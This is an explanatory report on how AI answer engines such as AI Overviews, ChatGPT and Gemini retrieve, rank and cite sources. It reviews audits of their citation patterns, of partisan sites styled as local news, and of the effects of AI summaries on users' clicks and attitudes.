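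ChatGPT can also use stored details about a user. If someone has told it that they are vegan and live in San Francisco, it may turn a request for nearby restaurants into a search for good vegan restaurants in San Francisco. This is helpful, but two people who type the same words can get answers drawn from different sources. A library catalog's "see" references, by contrast, send every reader who looks up the same word to the same heading.

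Google sends out several related queries at once, a technique it calls query fan-out. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for weedkillers, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. Fan-out finds pages that the original wording would have missed. But all three queries are about getting rid of weeds or preventing them, so they would probably miss a page in favor of leaving weeds for the bees.

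Even trivial changes in a query's wording affect which sources are chosen. Grossman and colleagues edited 200 queries without changing their meaning, for example by turning "what is" into "what's" or adding a question mark. They compared the lists of sources using rank-biased overlap, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top.

| System | Same query, run twice | Original and edited query |
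|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google results | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The edits have little effect on Gemini, but only because its sources already vary so much from one run to the next. AI Overviews whose sources changed more also had larger changes in their text (a correlation of 0.62).

### What is in the index?

The search can find only what somebody has put in the index. Google's AI features can use a page only if it is in the ordinary search index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short extract under a link. Google's earlier guidance page, *AI features and your website*, listed no other technical requirements. The current guide, introduced in May (Google, 2026), adds that the site must not have opted out of the AI features.

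ChatGPT depends on more than one index. A website has to admit OpenAI's crawler, a program that visits pages and collects their text, and OpenAI also sends queries to outside search providers. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft's Bing was one of them and that OpenAI hadn't named the rest. If a page never appears in ChatGPT, its owner could have trouble working out which index it is missing from.

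Grossman and colleagues found little overlap between the sources in Google's AI Overviews and the ordinary results below them, even though both draw on the same index and Google describes its AI features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems". They divided the number of sources on both lists by the number on at least one, and the average was 0.18. Two lists of nine pages with three in common would score 3/15, or 0.2. Fan-out probably accounts for part of the difference, since the overview draws on results for questions the user never typed.

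### Matching words and matching meanings

Keyword search gives a document credit for containing the words of the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives more credit for rare words and less for each repetition. With the settings Tannenbaum uses, a word that appears *f* times in a document of average length earns

*f* × 2.5 / (*f* + 1.5)

before the software multiplies this by the word's rarity. One appearance earns 1, two earn 1.43 and ten earn 2.17. The credit can never reach 2.5, so it doesn't help much to repeat a word over and over. A document that never uses the word earns nothing for it, even if it is the best source on the subject. For the same reason, many of Gross and Taylor's searches would have missed books without the subject headings.

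Vector search gets around this by comparing meanings. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In an example from the newsletter Humane Ingenuity, "boxer" and "pugilist" have almost identical vectors, while the vector for "fighter" is a little further away.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

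cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

To get the top part, the software multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. To get the bottom part, it multiplies the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (1, 2), a document at (2, 4) points in the same direction and scores 1. A document at (2, 1) scores 4/5, or 0.8, and one at (2, −1) scores 0.

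How well keyword search compares with vector search depends on the question. In a small test reported in *Can an LLM and a keyword index replace embeddings?*, Meiyappan (2026) found that keyword search scored within about one point out of 100 of vector search when the question and answer shared words or close synonyms. Its score dropped by 8 to 9% when the answer used completely different words.

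Unless someone sets a minimum score, vector search always returns the documents nearest to the query, however far away they are, so a reader may not realize that the index has nothing on the subject.

### The Library of Congress's phantom record

In 2026 the Library of Congress tried vector search on its catalog. *AI Sandbox Series* (Downes, 2026) quotes Matthew Miller's October post about the experiment on The Signal, a Library blog. Staff took the subject headings, classification, summaries, tables of contents and notes from about 20.3 million records. They used an Amazon model to turn each record into a vector of 1,024 numbers (Newsroom America, *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors*, 2026). Anyone can download the vectors, which contain nearly 21 billion numbers in total.

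Staff first used the vectors to help catalogers. For a record without subject headings, the software finds the most similar records and suggests their headings. The Library points out that it can't invent a heading, because every suggestion comes from a real record. But a real heading can still be wrong for the book, and the tool can only repeat catalogers' past choices. In 2015 it would presumably have suggested "Illegal aliens" for a new book about undocumented immigrants.

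The second use was for readers, whose research questions don't look much like catalog records. A question's vector may therefore land some distance from the records that would answer it, so the Library had a language model invent a record for a book that would answer the question, with a title, subject headings, classification and summary. Downes quotes the Library as calling this a "phantom record". The software turns the phantom record into a vector and returns the real records whose vectors are closest.

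Suppose someone asks how Mexican American women in San Antonio got through the Depression. The model might invent a catalog record with a plausible title and headings for Mexican American women and for San Antonio, and class the book under women. The book doesn't need to exist, because the software uses the record only to find books with similar records, which should include Blackwelder's *Women of the Depression*. The model has made the same choice here as the cataloger at Texas A&M. If it had classed the imaginary book under Texas, the search would probably have moved a little closer to Beane's *Texas thirties*.

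Commercial systems do something similar. In *When AI Search Makes Up the Query Input*, Tay (2026) saw some of the inner workings of an academic search tool and found that it writes whole passages to search with. Asked whether Google Scholar is enough for a systematic review, such a tool might search with a passage stating that it is not enough. Tay argues that this is less alarming than it sounds because even a false passage can lead to the right documents. Such a passage can find documents on the right subject, but it is less clear that it is equally likely to find documents on both sides of the question. A vendor could test this by generating one passage for each answer and comparing the search results.

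Readers usually can't check how an answer engine chose its sources. Tay notes that products such as Web of Science Smart Search and Scopus AI show the keyword search they ran but not what they used for the vector search.

### Merging the two lists

Many systems run both kinds of search and merge the results, which engineers call hybrid search. The scores aren't comparable, since BM25 has no fixed maximum and cosine similarity can't go above 1. A common solution is reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher proposed in 2009. It ignores the scores and uses only each document's place in each list:

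score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank)

A document that ranks 1st in one list and 8th in the other scores 1/61 + 1/68, or 0.0311. It loses to a document that ranks 3rd in both, which scores 2/63, or 0.0317. Without the 60 added to each rank, the first document would win, 1.125 to 0.667. If the constant is a whole number, the second document wins only when it is 4 or more. Few people will notice the choice of constant, but the engineer who makes it is deciding whether to favor documents that do fairly well in both lists or ones that come first in one, much like the editors who decided how many numbers to give Christianity.

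The method penalizes a document even more heavily if it appears in only one list. A document ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores 0.0164, less than the 0.0182 for a document ranked 50th in both. If someone searches for an unusual name, a page that uses it might rank first in one list but fall below dozens of mediocre pages in the combined ranking because its vector is in the wrong area.

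### Five places

Next, a slower, more thorough model reranks the remaining documents by comparing each one with the question. In the tool Tay examined, a language model sorted results into categories such as "Very relevant" and "Relevant". Reranking can move a low-ranked document up, but only if the reranker receives it. Primo's Research Assistant reranks at most 30 results and keeps five, so the document in 31st place is excluded even if it is the best one.

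The number of documents kept matters because only those go into the model's context, the text it is given when it writes. Here are six documents merged with the formula above, in a system that keeps five and has no reranker.

| Document | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Merged score | Reaches the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0.0317 | Yes |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.0315 | Yes |
| C | 2 | 5 | 0.0315 | Yes |
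| D | 5 | 2 | 0.0315 | Yes |
| E | 4 | 4 | 0.0313 | Yes |
| F | 1 | 8 | 0.0311 | No |

Document F matches the user's words best, but its score is about half a percent lower than E's, so E goes to the model and F gets no exposure. On a page of ten links, F would have been sixth, and a persistent reader could still have found it.

Some systems shorten long pages to save room, so a selected document can still lose part of its text. If the software cuts the one paragraph that answers the question, including the page doesn't help.

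### Writing the answer and citing sources

The model doesn't have to use everything it receives. Tannenbaum analyzed 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models to questions that didn't name a brand, and checked whether each answer mentioned a particular company. When the engine neither searched for the company by name nor cited its website, GPT mentioned the company 2.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8%. When the engine cited the website without searching for the company by name, the rates were 49.0% and 58.4%.

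Answers that cited a company's website were clearly more likely to name the company, but about half of them still didn't. This doesn't prove that the citation caused the mention, because a model that already associates a company with the question may be more likely both to name it and to cite its website. Tannenbaum describes the analysis as observational for this sort of reason, although the link also held across repeated runs of the same question on the same engine.

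The last step is to attach citations, which don't reliably show where an answer came from. Grossman and colleagues found an example in December 2025, when people were searching for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua that hadn't started yet. The AI Overview listed Paul as the winner and cited several sources, but only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, included that claim. A reader who saw the row of sources would reasonably have assumed that they agreed.

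Most cited sources also get little attention. AI Overviews in the study had 9.24 sources on average but showed only three automatically. Users had to click "Show all" or a link icon in the text to see the others.

### What makes a model prefer one document?

Researchers have studied which features help a document get through these steps. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein at Berkeley gave language models web pages with conflicting answers to controversial questions. The models relied heavily on how closely a page matched the question and largely ignored features that people care about, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

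Those models are long out of date, but later work supports the finding about relevance. Tannenbaum reports that Bajemon and Rochet (2026) tested general page-quality scores of the kind consultants sell and found them poor predictors of which pages an engine would cite. Relevance to the particular question was a considerably better predictor.

Sharing words with the question is a weaker advantage. For 199 questions, Tannenbaum measured how well the best page on one organization's website matched the wording, then checked whether the engines cited the site. If you pick one question where Gemini cited the site and one where it didn't, the first has the better match 64.1% of the time. For GPT the figure is 54.5%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The test may understate the effect, because the engines gave their answers in July 2026 and the copy of the website dates from September.

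AI-written text may also have an advantage. Grossman and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which AI-based retrieval favored it. The systems in those studies chose from limited sets of documents, so the effect could be smaller on the open web. Phantom passages might make it larger, since a passage written by one model will probably resemble text written by another.

A source's position matters in the model's context as well as on the results page. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) showed that models used information better when it was at the beginning or end of a long input than when it was in the middle. Newer models handle long inputs much better, and the effect should be small with five short extracts, but a system that passes 50 extracts to the model may still have the problem.

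The evidence on signs of authority is mixed. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term "generative engine optimization" (GEO), reported in 2024 that adding quotations, statistics and references to a page made it more prominent in AI answers. This seems to contradict the Berkeley finding about references, but their study measured how much of the answer came from the page, while the Berkeley study measured which side the answer supported. An answer could easily quote one page's statistics and still support another page's position.

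### Publishers who optimize

Companies now sell GEO to publishers and brands, though Grossman and colleagues note that other researchers dispute how well it works. Google tells website owners to ignore most of the popular tricks. It says they don't need to create special files for AI systems, break their pages into small pieces or rewrite anything for machines. Making a separate page for every likely fan-out query to manipulate the results violates Google's spam policy.

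Google would prefer that nobody tried to game its results, and the consultants need clients who believe it can be done. Google's advice fits the evidence fairly well, because a page that answers the question has an advantage at most steps. But a business that can afford to write a good page for each of its customers' questions will also get more chances to be chosen than a small charity with one page on everything. Library catalogs had less of this problem because the cataloger chose the headings, not the publisher.

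### Publishers who leave, and publishers with deals

Other publishers have opted out of being sources. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers that Gemini never cited for any of their queries, although Google Search and AI Overviews each retrieved them for at least 20. They include Reuters, the BBC, *Nature* and *The New York Times*. All 21 use a setting called Google-Extended to bar Google from using their pages to train Gemini or as sources for its answers. Leaving them out followed the publishers' wishes, but a user who asked Gemini about a medical study would have had no way of knowing that *Nature* was excluded.

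Google says that this setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. But Grossman and colleagues found that sites using it were significantly less likely to appear in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, even after controlling for each site's popularity and type of content. They don't know why, but sites that block AI may share another trait, such as having a paywall, that makes them less useful for a summary.

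Until 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to give up its snippets or leave Google Search. In June, under pressure from the UK's competition regulator, Google began testing a separate control, which it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. A site that opts out gets no traffic from the AI features but keeps its ordinary ranking. The control covers a whole site, but the regulator has given Google until March 2027 to offer one for single pages, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Every site is included by default, so a small publisher that never hears of the control stays in.

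Opting out also gives a publisher only limited protection. Google warns, according to PPC Land, that material from other sites may look similar to material from the site that opted out. If a newspaper opts out but a dozen websites have rewritten its story, the AI Overview can still summarize the story and will cite the rewrites.

Licensing deals can add sources. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT search in 2024, it said it used material "provided directly by our partners" as well as outside search engines. *Introducing ChatGPT search* lists Reuters and Condé Nast, which owns *WIRED*, among those partners. Reuters and *WIRED* are both on the list of publishers that Gemini never cited, and Primo's Research Assistant excludes Condé Nast. Whether a reader can get an answer based on a *WIRED* article therefore depends partly on which company's tool they use.

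Each publisher that leaves also helps another. If the publisher of document A in the table above blocks the crawler, the other documents move up and F takes fifth place. The user still sees five sources, and nothing on the screen shows that the best one is missing.

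## Which sources do answer engines favor?

Outsiders can't see the documents that an answer engine considered and dropped, but they can count the ones it cites. Several groups did this on a large scale in 2025 and 2026, and their counts clearly show that the engines cite different sources from each other and from ordinary search. A difference isn't necessarily a bias, though. If two librarians were asked about San Antonio in the Depression, one might recommend Blackwelder and the other Garcia, and neither would be wrong. A selection is biased only if it fails some standard, such as accuracy or a fair hearing for both sides of a dispute, and many of the counts don't include one.

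It also matters who ran the audits. University researchers ran most of the large ones, but some of the others come from companies that sell a remedy for the problem they measured.

### Each company has its favorite news outlets

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) analyzed 366,087 citations from 12 models made by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The citations came from about 24,000 conversations between March and May 2025, on a website where people ask two AI search systems a question and choose the better answer. News outlets received 9% of the citations, slightly less than social media.

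Within that 9%, OpenAI's models relied heavily on a few outlets. Reuters received 22.8% of their news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. The top 20 outlets received 67.3%, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. The most cited outlet was the Indian site indiatimes.com for Google's models and the BBC for Perplexity's.

Concentration on this scale gives a few editors a lot of influence, but it has innocent explanations. Reuters covers much of the world's news, and if it reported an event first, citing it is better than citing somebody's rewrite. OpenAI also named Reuters as a partner when it launched ChatGPT search, so the partnership may have increased Reuters's citations. Yang's data can't separate the effect of the partnership from that of Reuters's reporting.

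### Do the engines lean left?

Yang also scored each outlet's political leaning by who had shared it on Twitter, using accounts matched to American voter registrations. Outlets that were shared mostly by Democrats counted as left-leaning.

| Models from | Left-leaning | Center | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 75.2% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 72.8% | 1.2% |

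(Yang's figures for Google add up to slightly more than 100%.) Yang calls this a "pronounced liberal bias". The gap between left and right is large, but a fair share for right-leaning outlets would depend on how much of the relevant reporting they publish, and Yang gives no figure for that. Most of the questions also weren't about politics.

Some of the labels are also odd. The outlets labeled left-leaning that the models cited most include the Chinese portal Sina, the Russian business site RBC and Know Your Meme, which explains internet jokes. American Democrats may well have shared these sites more than Republicans did, but that is very weak evidence of a Chinese portal's politics.

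In a study described by Yang, Jaidka and Furniturewala (2025) sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to a search tool they had built from GPT-4o and a news database. The AI tool leaned slightly less left than Google News. This suggests that answer engines' lean comes mostly from the news that search systems already favor, though a homemade tool may not behave like ChatGPT.

Users seem unlikely to push the companies to change. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, people preferred longer answers, and neither the politics nor the quality of the outlets significantly affected their choice.

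### How different are the sources from Google's results?

Some chatbots' sources overlap even less with Google's ordinary results than Grossman and colleagues found for AI Overviews. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the websites AI systems cited with those in Google's top ten for 1,000 requests to rank consumer products and services, such as laptops and airlines. The average overlap was 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity's Sonar Pro. GPT-4o cited none of Google's top ten websites for more than half of the requests.

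Google and the AI systems also favored different kinds of sources. For a separate set of 300 questions about consumer electronics, social media and forums supplied 34% of Google's results but 8% of GPT-4o's sources and 1% of Claude's. The AI systems cited more reviews from independent media, and some cited manufacturers more often. Gemini took 46% of its sources from companies' own sites, compared with Google's 26%. The AI systems' sources were also newer. The median page about electronics was 62 days old for Claude and 130 for Google.

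Whether this is an improvement depends on what the shopper needs. Professional reviews are usually a better guide to a new laptop's screen than forums, but forums are where owners report that the battery died after a year. Relying on manufacturers makes sense when shoppers only want to find a store, but it is harder to defend when they want to know which product is best.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the largest audit of AI Overviews. It covered 55,393 trending searches run between March 13 and April 21, 2026, of which 7,583 produced an overview. On average, 29.8% of the websites an overview cited appeared nowhere on the first page of ordinary results, even though those pages had about 32 links each. This fits poorly with Google's statement that overviews contain information "backed up by top web results".

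But the cited websites missing from the first page scored no lower for credibility than those that appeared on it. Xu and colleagues used a score from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings. The missing websites averaged 0.757, and the others averaged 0.724.

The comparison between overviews and ordinary results depends on how far down the page a reader looks.

| Ordinary results included | AI Overview sources | Ordinary results |
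|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The overviews' average changes slightly from row to row because some searches had no scored link near the top. Overviews score higher than the whole results page mainly because half of the page's links go to platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, compared with 14.2% of the overviews' sources. Someone who clicks only on the first link or two would get slightly higher-scoring sources from ordinary search. The scores leave out many websites because nobody has rated them, and just over half of the searches were about sports.

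AI Overviews also spread their citations more widely than the ordinary search results did. Their five most cited websites received 20% of the citations, while the top five in the ordinary results had 47% of the links. Yang's worry about a few dominant outlets therefore applies much better to OpenAI's news citations in 2025 than to AI Overviews a year later.

### Encyclopedias and forums

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares the 100 websites that each of several systems cited most when given 11,000 real Google queries. The lists for AI Overviews and ordinary Google results overlapped by 68%, while those for AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini with web search overlapped by only 24%. Even systems that favor the same websites overall can choose different ones for a particular question.

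They also sorted the cited websites by type. About half fit none of the main categories, and the table gives the shares for some of those categories.

| Type of website | GPT-4o-mini with search | Perplexity with Grok | AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference | 27.3% | 13.1% | 10.3% | 11.0% |
| News | 7.2% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Government and institutions | 7.0% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
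| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

GPT-4o-mini's preference for encyclopedias is reasonable for these queries, which date from about 2018 and mostly ask for facts. It would poorly serve someone who wants to know what living with an illness is like. The audit shows that the system a user chooses affects which kinds of source they see, but not which system selects sources best.

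### What the summary keeps

A source can appear under an answer without contributing much to it. Huang and colleagues took 1,100 queries for each system, split the answers into claims and used a language model to estimate how well each cited source supported them. If an answer's three sources have support scores of 60%, 50% and 10%, the average is 40% and the third source is 30 points below it.

In AI Overviews, social media and forums scored 22.1 points below the average for the sources cited with them. Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above, and government sites 3.5 points below. Wikipedia's largest advantage was 9.6 points, in Perplexity.

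A list of sources that includes Reddit can therefore make an answer look more varied than it is. But leaving out most of a Reddit thread may be justified. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't assess the quality of the unused material.

Some of the gap may also come from the method. The scoring used each document's best-matching passage, and a long document has more passages that could match. When the researchers averaged the passages instead, in a smaller sample, the apparent disadvantage of sources under 200 words in AI Overviews fell from 21.7 points to 1.1. Forum posts are often short, so their 22.1 points may be too high as well.

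Web search also made GPT-4o-mini sound more certain, reducing its use of tentative words such as "perhaps" by 40%. This could be an improvement, because a model that has just looked something up has less reason to hedge. To show that the model was overconfident, the researchers would have to compare the wording of each answer with that of its sources.

Xu and colleagues checked the opposite problem, claims in the answer that aren't in the sources. They split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and found that 11.0% lacked proper support. For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the sources disagreed with each other about the rest. The true rate may be lower because the researchers couldn't check videos and social media posts. If those supported every claim in the answers that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Answers with better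 sources didn't reliably have fewer unsupported claims, so improving source selection wouldn't fix this problem by itself.

The model's training can also outweigh its sources. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rank products and firms from a set of extracts, then swapped two names throughout the extracts and asked again. Rankings of well-known names moved by an average of 2.60 places, and rankings of obscure ones by 4.63. They concluded that the model relied more on its training for the well-known names.

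That is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Shuffling the extracts without changing their wording moved the rankings nearly as much, by 2.30 and 4.15 places. Swapping two names in a list of ten moves the average entry by at most 1.8 places, which happens when the two are first and last. Most of the movement was probably instability, which is also a problem for anyone who relies on the ranking.

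### Sources written by AI

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often answer engines cite AI-written text. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, through the same websites ordinary users use. The answers cited 26,266 different sources. They could extract text from 19,154 of these, and Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 3,056 of those (about 16%) as AI-written.

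The researchers first tested the detector for errors. It correctly identified all 200 human texts in one test, but it missed 31.4% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated texts among the cited sources, their real share would be about 23%. This estimate is rough because nobody could confirm that AI wrote all 105 articles.

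Copilot had the highest share of flagged sources, at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. These percentages don't quite match the paper's source counts, but the counts give the same order.

The 25 most cited websites received 23.8% of all citations but accounted for only 2.9% of the sources flagged as AI-written. Engines mostly pick up such pages when they cite obscure websites, but citing a wider range of websites doesn't necessarily mean citing more AI-written pages. ChatGPT cited the most websites of the four engines, 3,964, and had the lowest share of AI-written sources.

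These findings don't show that answer engines prefer AI-written text. That would require knowing what share of the available material on these subjects was AI-written, which could be more or less than 16%. The findings also don't show that the flagged pages were wrong. Some were on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of biomedical papers, where a scientist may have used AI to improve the English. Others were on factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and admits that "Accuracy is hard," so an answer engine that cites it is giving the user an AI summary of another AI's summary.

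### Local newspapers and official sources

In October, Waugh (2026) reported in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* on research into how chatbots answer local questions. The research found that chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini often used official sources instead of local news publishers, even on subjects such as crime and local councils. The article appeared in Press Gazette, a news industry trade publication. Its readers lose visitors when an answer engine skips their websites.

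For a question about bin collection, the council is a better source than a newspaper because it sets the schedule, which the newspaper can only repeat. The choice is less clear for crime. The police know how many burglaries they recorded, but they have an interest in how the number looks, and a reporter may have talked to the victims. If someone asks whether the council spends its money well, an answer based only on the council's website would be one-sided.

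A single total for all local questions would therefore be a poor measure of bias. An audit could measure it better by separating questions on which the official body is the authority from questions about how well that body does its job.

Earlier work on Copilot provides better evidence of a geographic bias. Yang describes a study by Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai (2025) covering the months before Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. They asked Copilot the same questions in several languages, and it relied heavily on English-language British and American sources in every language. Taiwan has plenty of newspapers, whose reporters presumably knew more about the candidates.

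### Campaign sites that look like local news

The most worrying findings concern partisan websites styled as local news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots before the 2026 US midterm elections. Its analysts published the results in Politico on September 25, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarizes them. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

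The Alaska Independent, one of the sites in the news that summer, registered its web address on May 30, 2026. Readers could easily confuse it with the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news outlet. The Juneau Independent reported that an organization called American Independent Media was behind the new site. The Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind another new site, The Alaska Navigator. A voter who sees only a site's name in a citation can't tell from it who is behind the site or how new it is.

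The chatbots' results varied widely, and they don't match the results for AI-written sources.

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site (NewsGuard) | Sources flagged as AI-written (Allaham and Diakopoulos) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% | 7.3% |
| Copilot | 54.2% | 27.8% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% | 9.4% |
| Claude | 50.0% | Not tested |
| Gemini | 41.7% | 14.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% | Not tested |
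| Grok | 29.2% | Not tested |

ChatGPT did worst in one audit and best in the other, so a chatbot that does well on one kind of source may do badly on another. The percentages for partisan sites are based on 24 answers per chatbot, so the difference between Copilot's 13 and Gemini's ten could easily be chance, though the difference between ChatGPT's 17 and Grok's seven is probably real.

NewsGuard chose prompts that involved 12 particular sites, six on each side, so the 48.2% doesn't estimate how often chatbots cite such sites when answering ordinary election questions. The company also sells a browser extension for $4.95 a month that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, which is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test. Two news organizations did soon find similar problems.

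The analysts wrote in Politico that voters "are unknowingly being served partisan talking points", as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026). The audit strongly supports "unknowingly". It provides weaker evidence for "partisan talking points" because it counted citations, and a partisan site can also be the source of an accurate date or quotation.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, which may fully explain the difference. Literary warrant had a similar weakness, since subjects with more books were more likely to get headings. But one person with an AI model can fill a website in an afternoon, while publishing a book takes money and usually an editor.

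The Washington Post found a site of roughly this kind, the Ballot Brief, an election guide that one man, Ben Torres Ezrick, built with AI to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes the Post's tests, in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but by the second round of tests it was frequently linking to the Ballot Brief, so a good test result can apparently go out of date within a single campaign.

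In NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT's answer began with the claim that the Democrat, Sean McCann, had the "Most detailed published affordability plan", citing the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It was one of ten such sites, each promoting one Democrat in a competitive House race, and NPR couldn't find out who ran them.

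These cases show that someone with a political aim can get chatbots to cite a new website as if it were ordinary local reporting. Voters of either party would want to know that a source exists to promote one candidate, but the chatbots hardly ever told them. The cases don't show that the chatbots favor one party, since the Ballot Brief and the Beacon come from opposite sides. According to Huo, Google's products avoided promoting the sites that ChatGPT picked up, so the problem is at least partly preventable.

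## Does the choice of sources change what people believe?

The NewsGuard, NPR and Washington Post audits of partisan sites looked at what chatbots cited, not whether anyone's opinion changed. A voter in Michigan could have read the Kalamazoo Beacon's claim about Sean McCann and ignored it. For source selection to change beliefs, answers have to persuade people, and answers drawn from different sources have to persuade them of different things. It also matters whether people open the sources, because a reader who does may notice who wrote them. Researchers have mostly tested these questions separately, and they know much more about whether people click on sources than about whether their beliefs change.

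### Do people open the sources?

Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at Pew (2026) studied the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025 in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on one of the overview's first three sources in 1% of visits.

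Some of that gap may come from the searches themselves. Google shows overviews mostly for questions, and someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound may not need to click on anything. The gap remained when Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the length and wording of the query, though it was smaller for longer queries. They collected the results pages in April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview.

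An experiment avoids most of these problems. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, paid Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the space. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

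Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview made 0.38 clicks on outside websites per search, while people for whom it was hidden made 0.61. Overviews reduced clicks by about 38%, or 39.8% in the revised version that Agarwal and Sen later described in ProMarket. They also raised the share of searches that led to no outside website from 54% to 72%. When Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

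Links inside the overviews received only about 8% of all clicks, which is good evidence for Sundin's prediction that many users would never open them.

The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. Clicks on the first ordinary result fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12 per search. Overviews lower on the page didn't affect clicks. Library browsers similarly tend to pass over the bottom shelf. But Google chooses where each overview appears, so the searches with lower overviews may also have been different kinds of searches.

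When an overview keeps someone from clicking on a link, it doesn't always keep them from checking a claim. Many people would have clicked on the first link and believed whatever they read there, and even with the overviews hidden, more than half of the searches ended without a click. But the results do mean that most people who read an overview know its sources by name at best. After two weeks, the groups were equally satisfied with Google and equally trusting of AI-generated information. Agarwal and Sen didn't ask what people believed about the subjects they had looked up.

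### Does a summary change people's views?

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) examined this question in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. (This isn't the Xu who led the audit of AI Overviews.) They showed 2,004 American adults a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page for each topic always had the same 12 results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral.

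Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The favorable summary on raw milk included points about lactose intolerance and allergies but nothing about *E. coli*. A control group saw the 12 results with no summary.

On a six-point scale, attitudes toward the practice averaged 3.43 in the control group, 3.81 among people who saw a summary of benefits and 3.05 among people who saw a summary of harms. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers vary. Positive numbers mean a more favorable view.

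| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to do it | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| View of policy | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

(The policy row makes sense only if the researchers reversed the scale, because the questions asked about support for restrictions and people who had read about harms scored lower.)

An effect of a quarter of a standard deviation is small by the usual conventions, but the gap between the two summaries was twice that. It came to about three quarters of a point on the six-point scale, after people had spent about a minute and a half on the page. Two people who asked the same question could end up that far apart if their answer engines emphasized different results.

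Xu and colleagues report that everything in the summaries was already in the 12 results. The control group could read the same claims, so the summaries had their effect by repeating some of them and leaving out the rest. The balanced list of links on the same page didn't cancel that effect.

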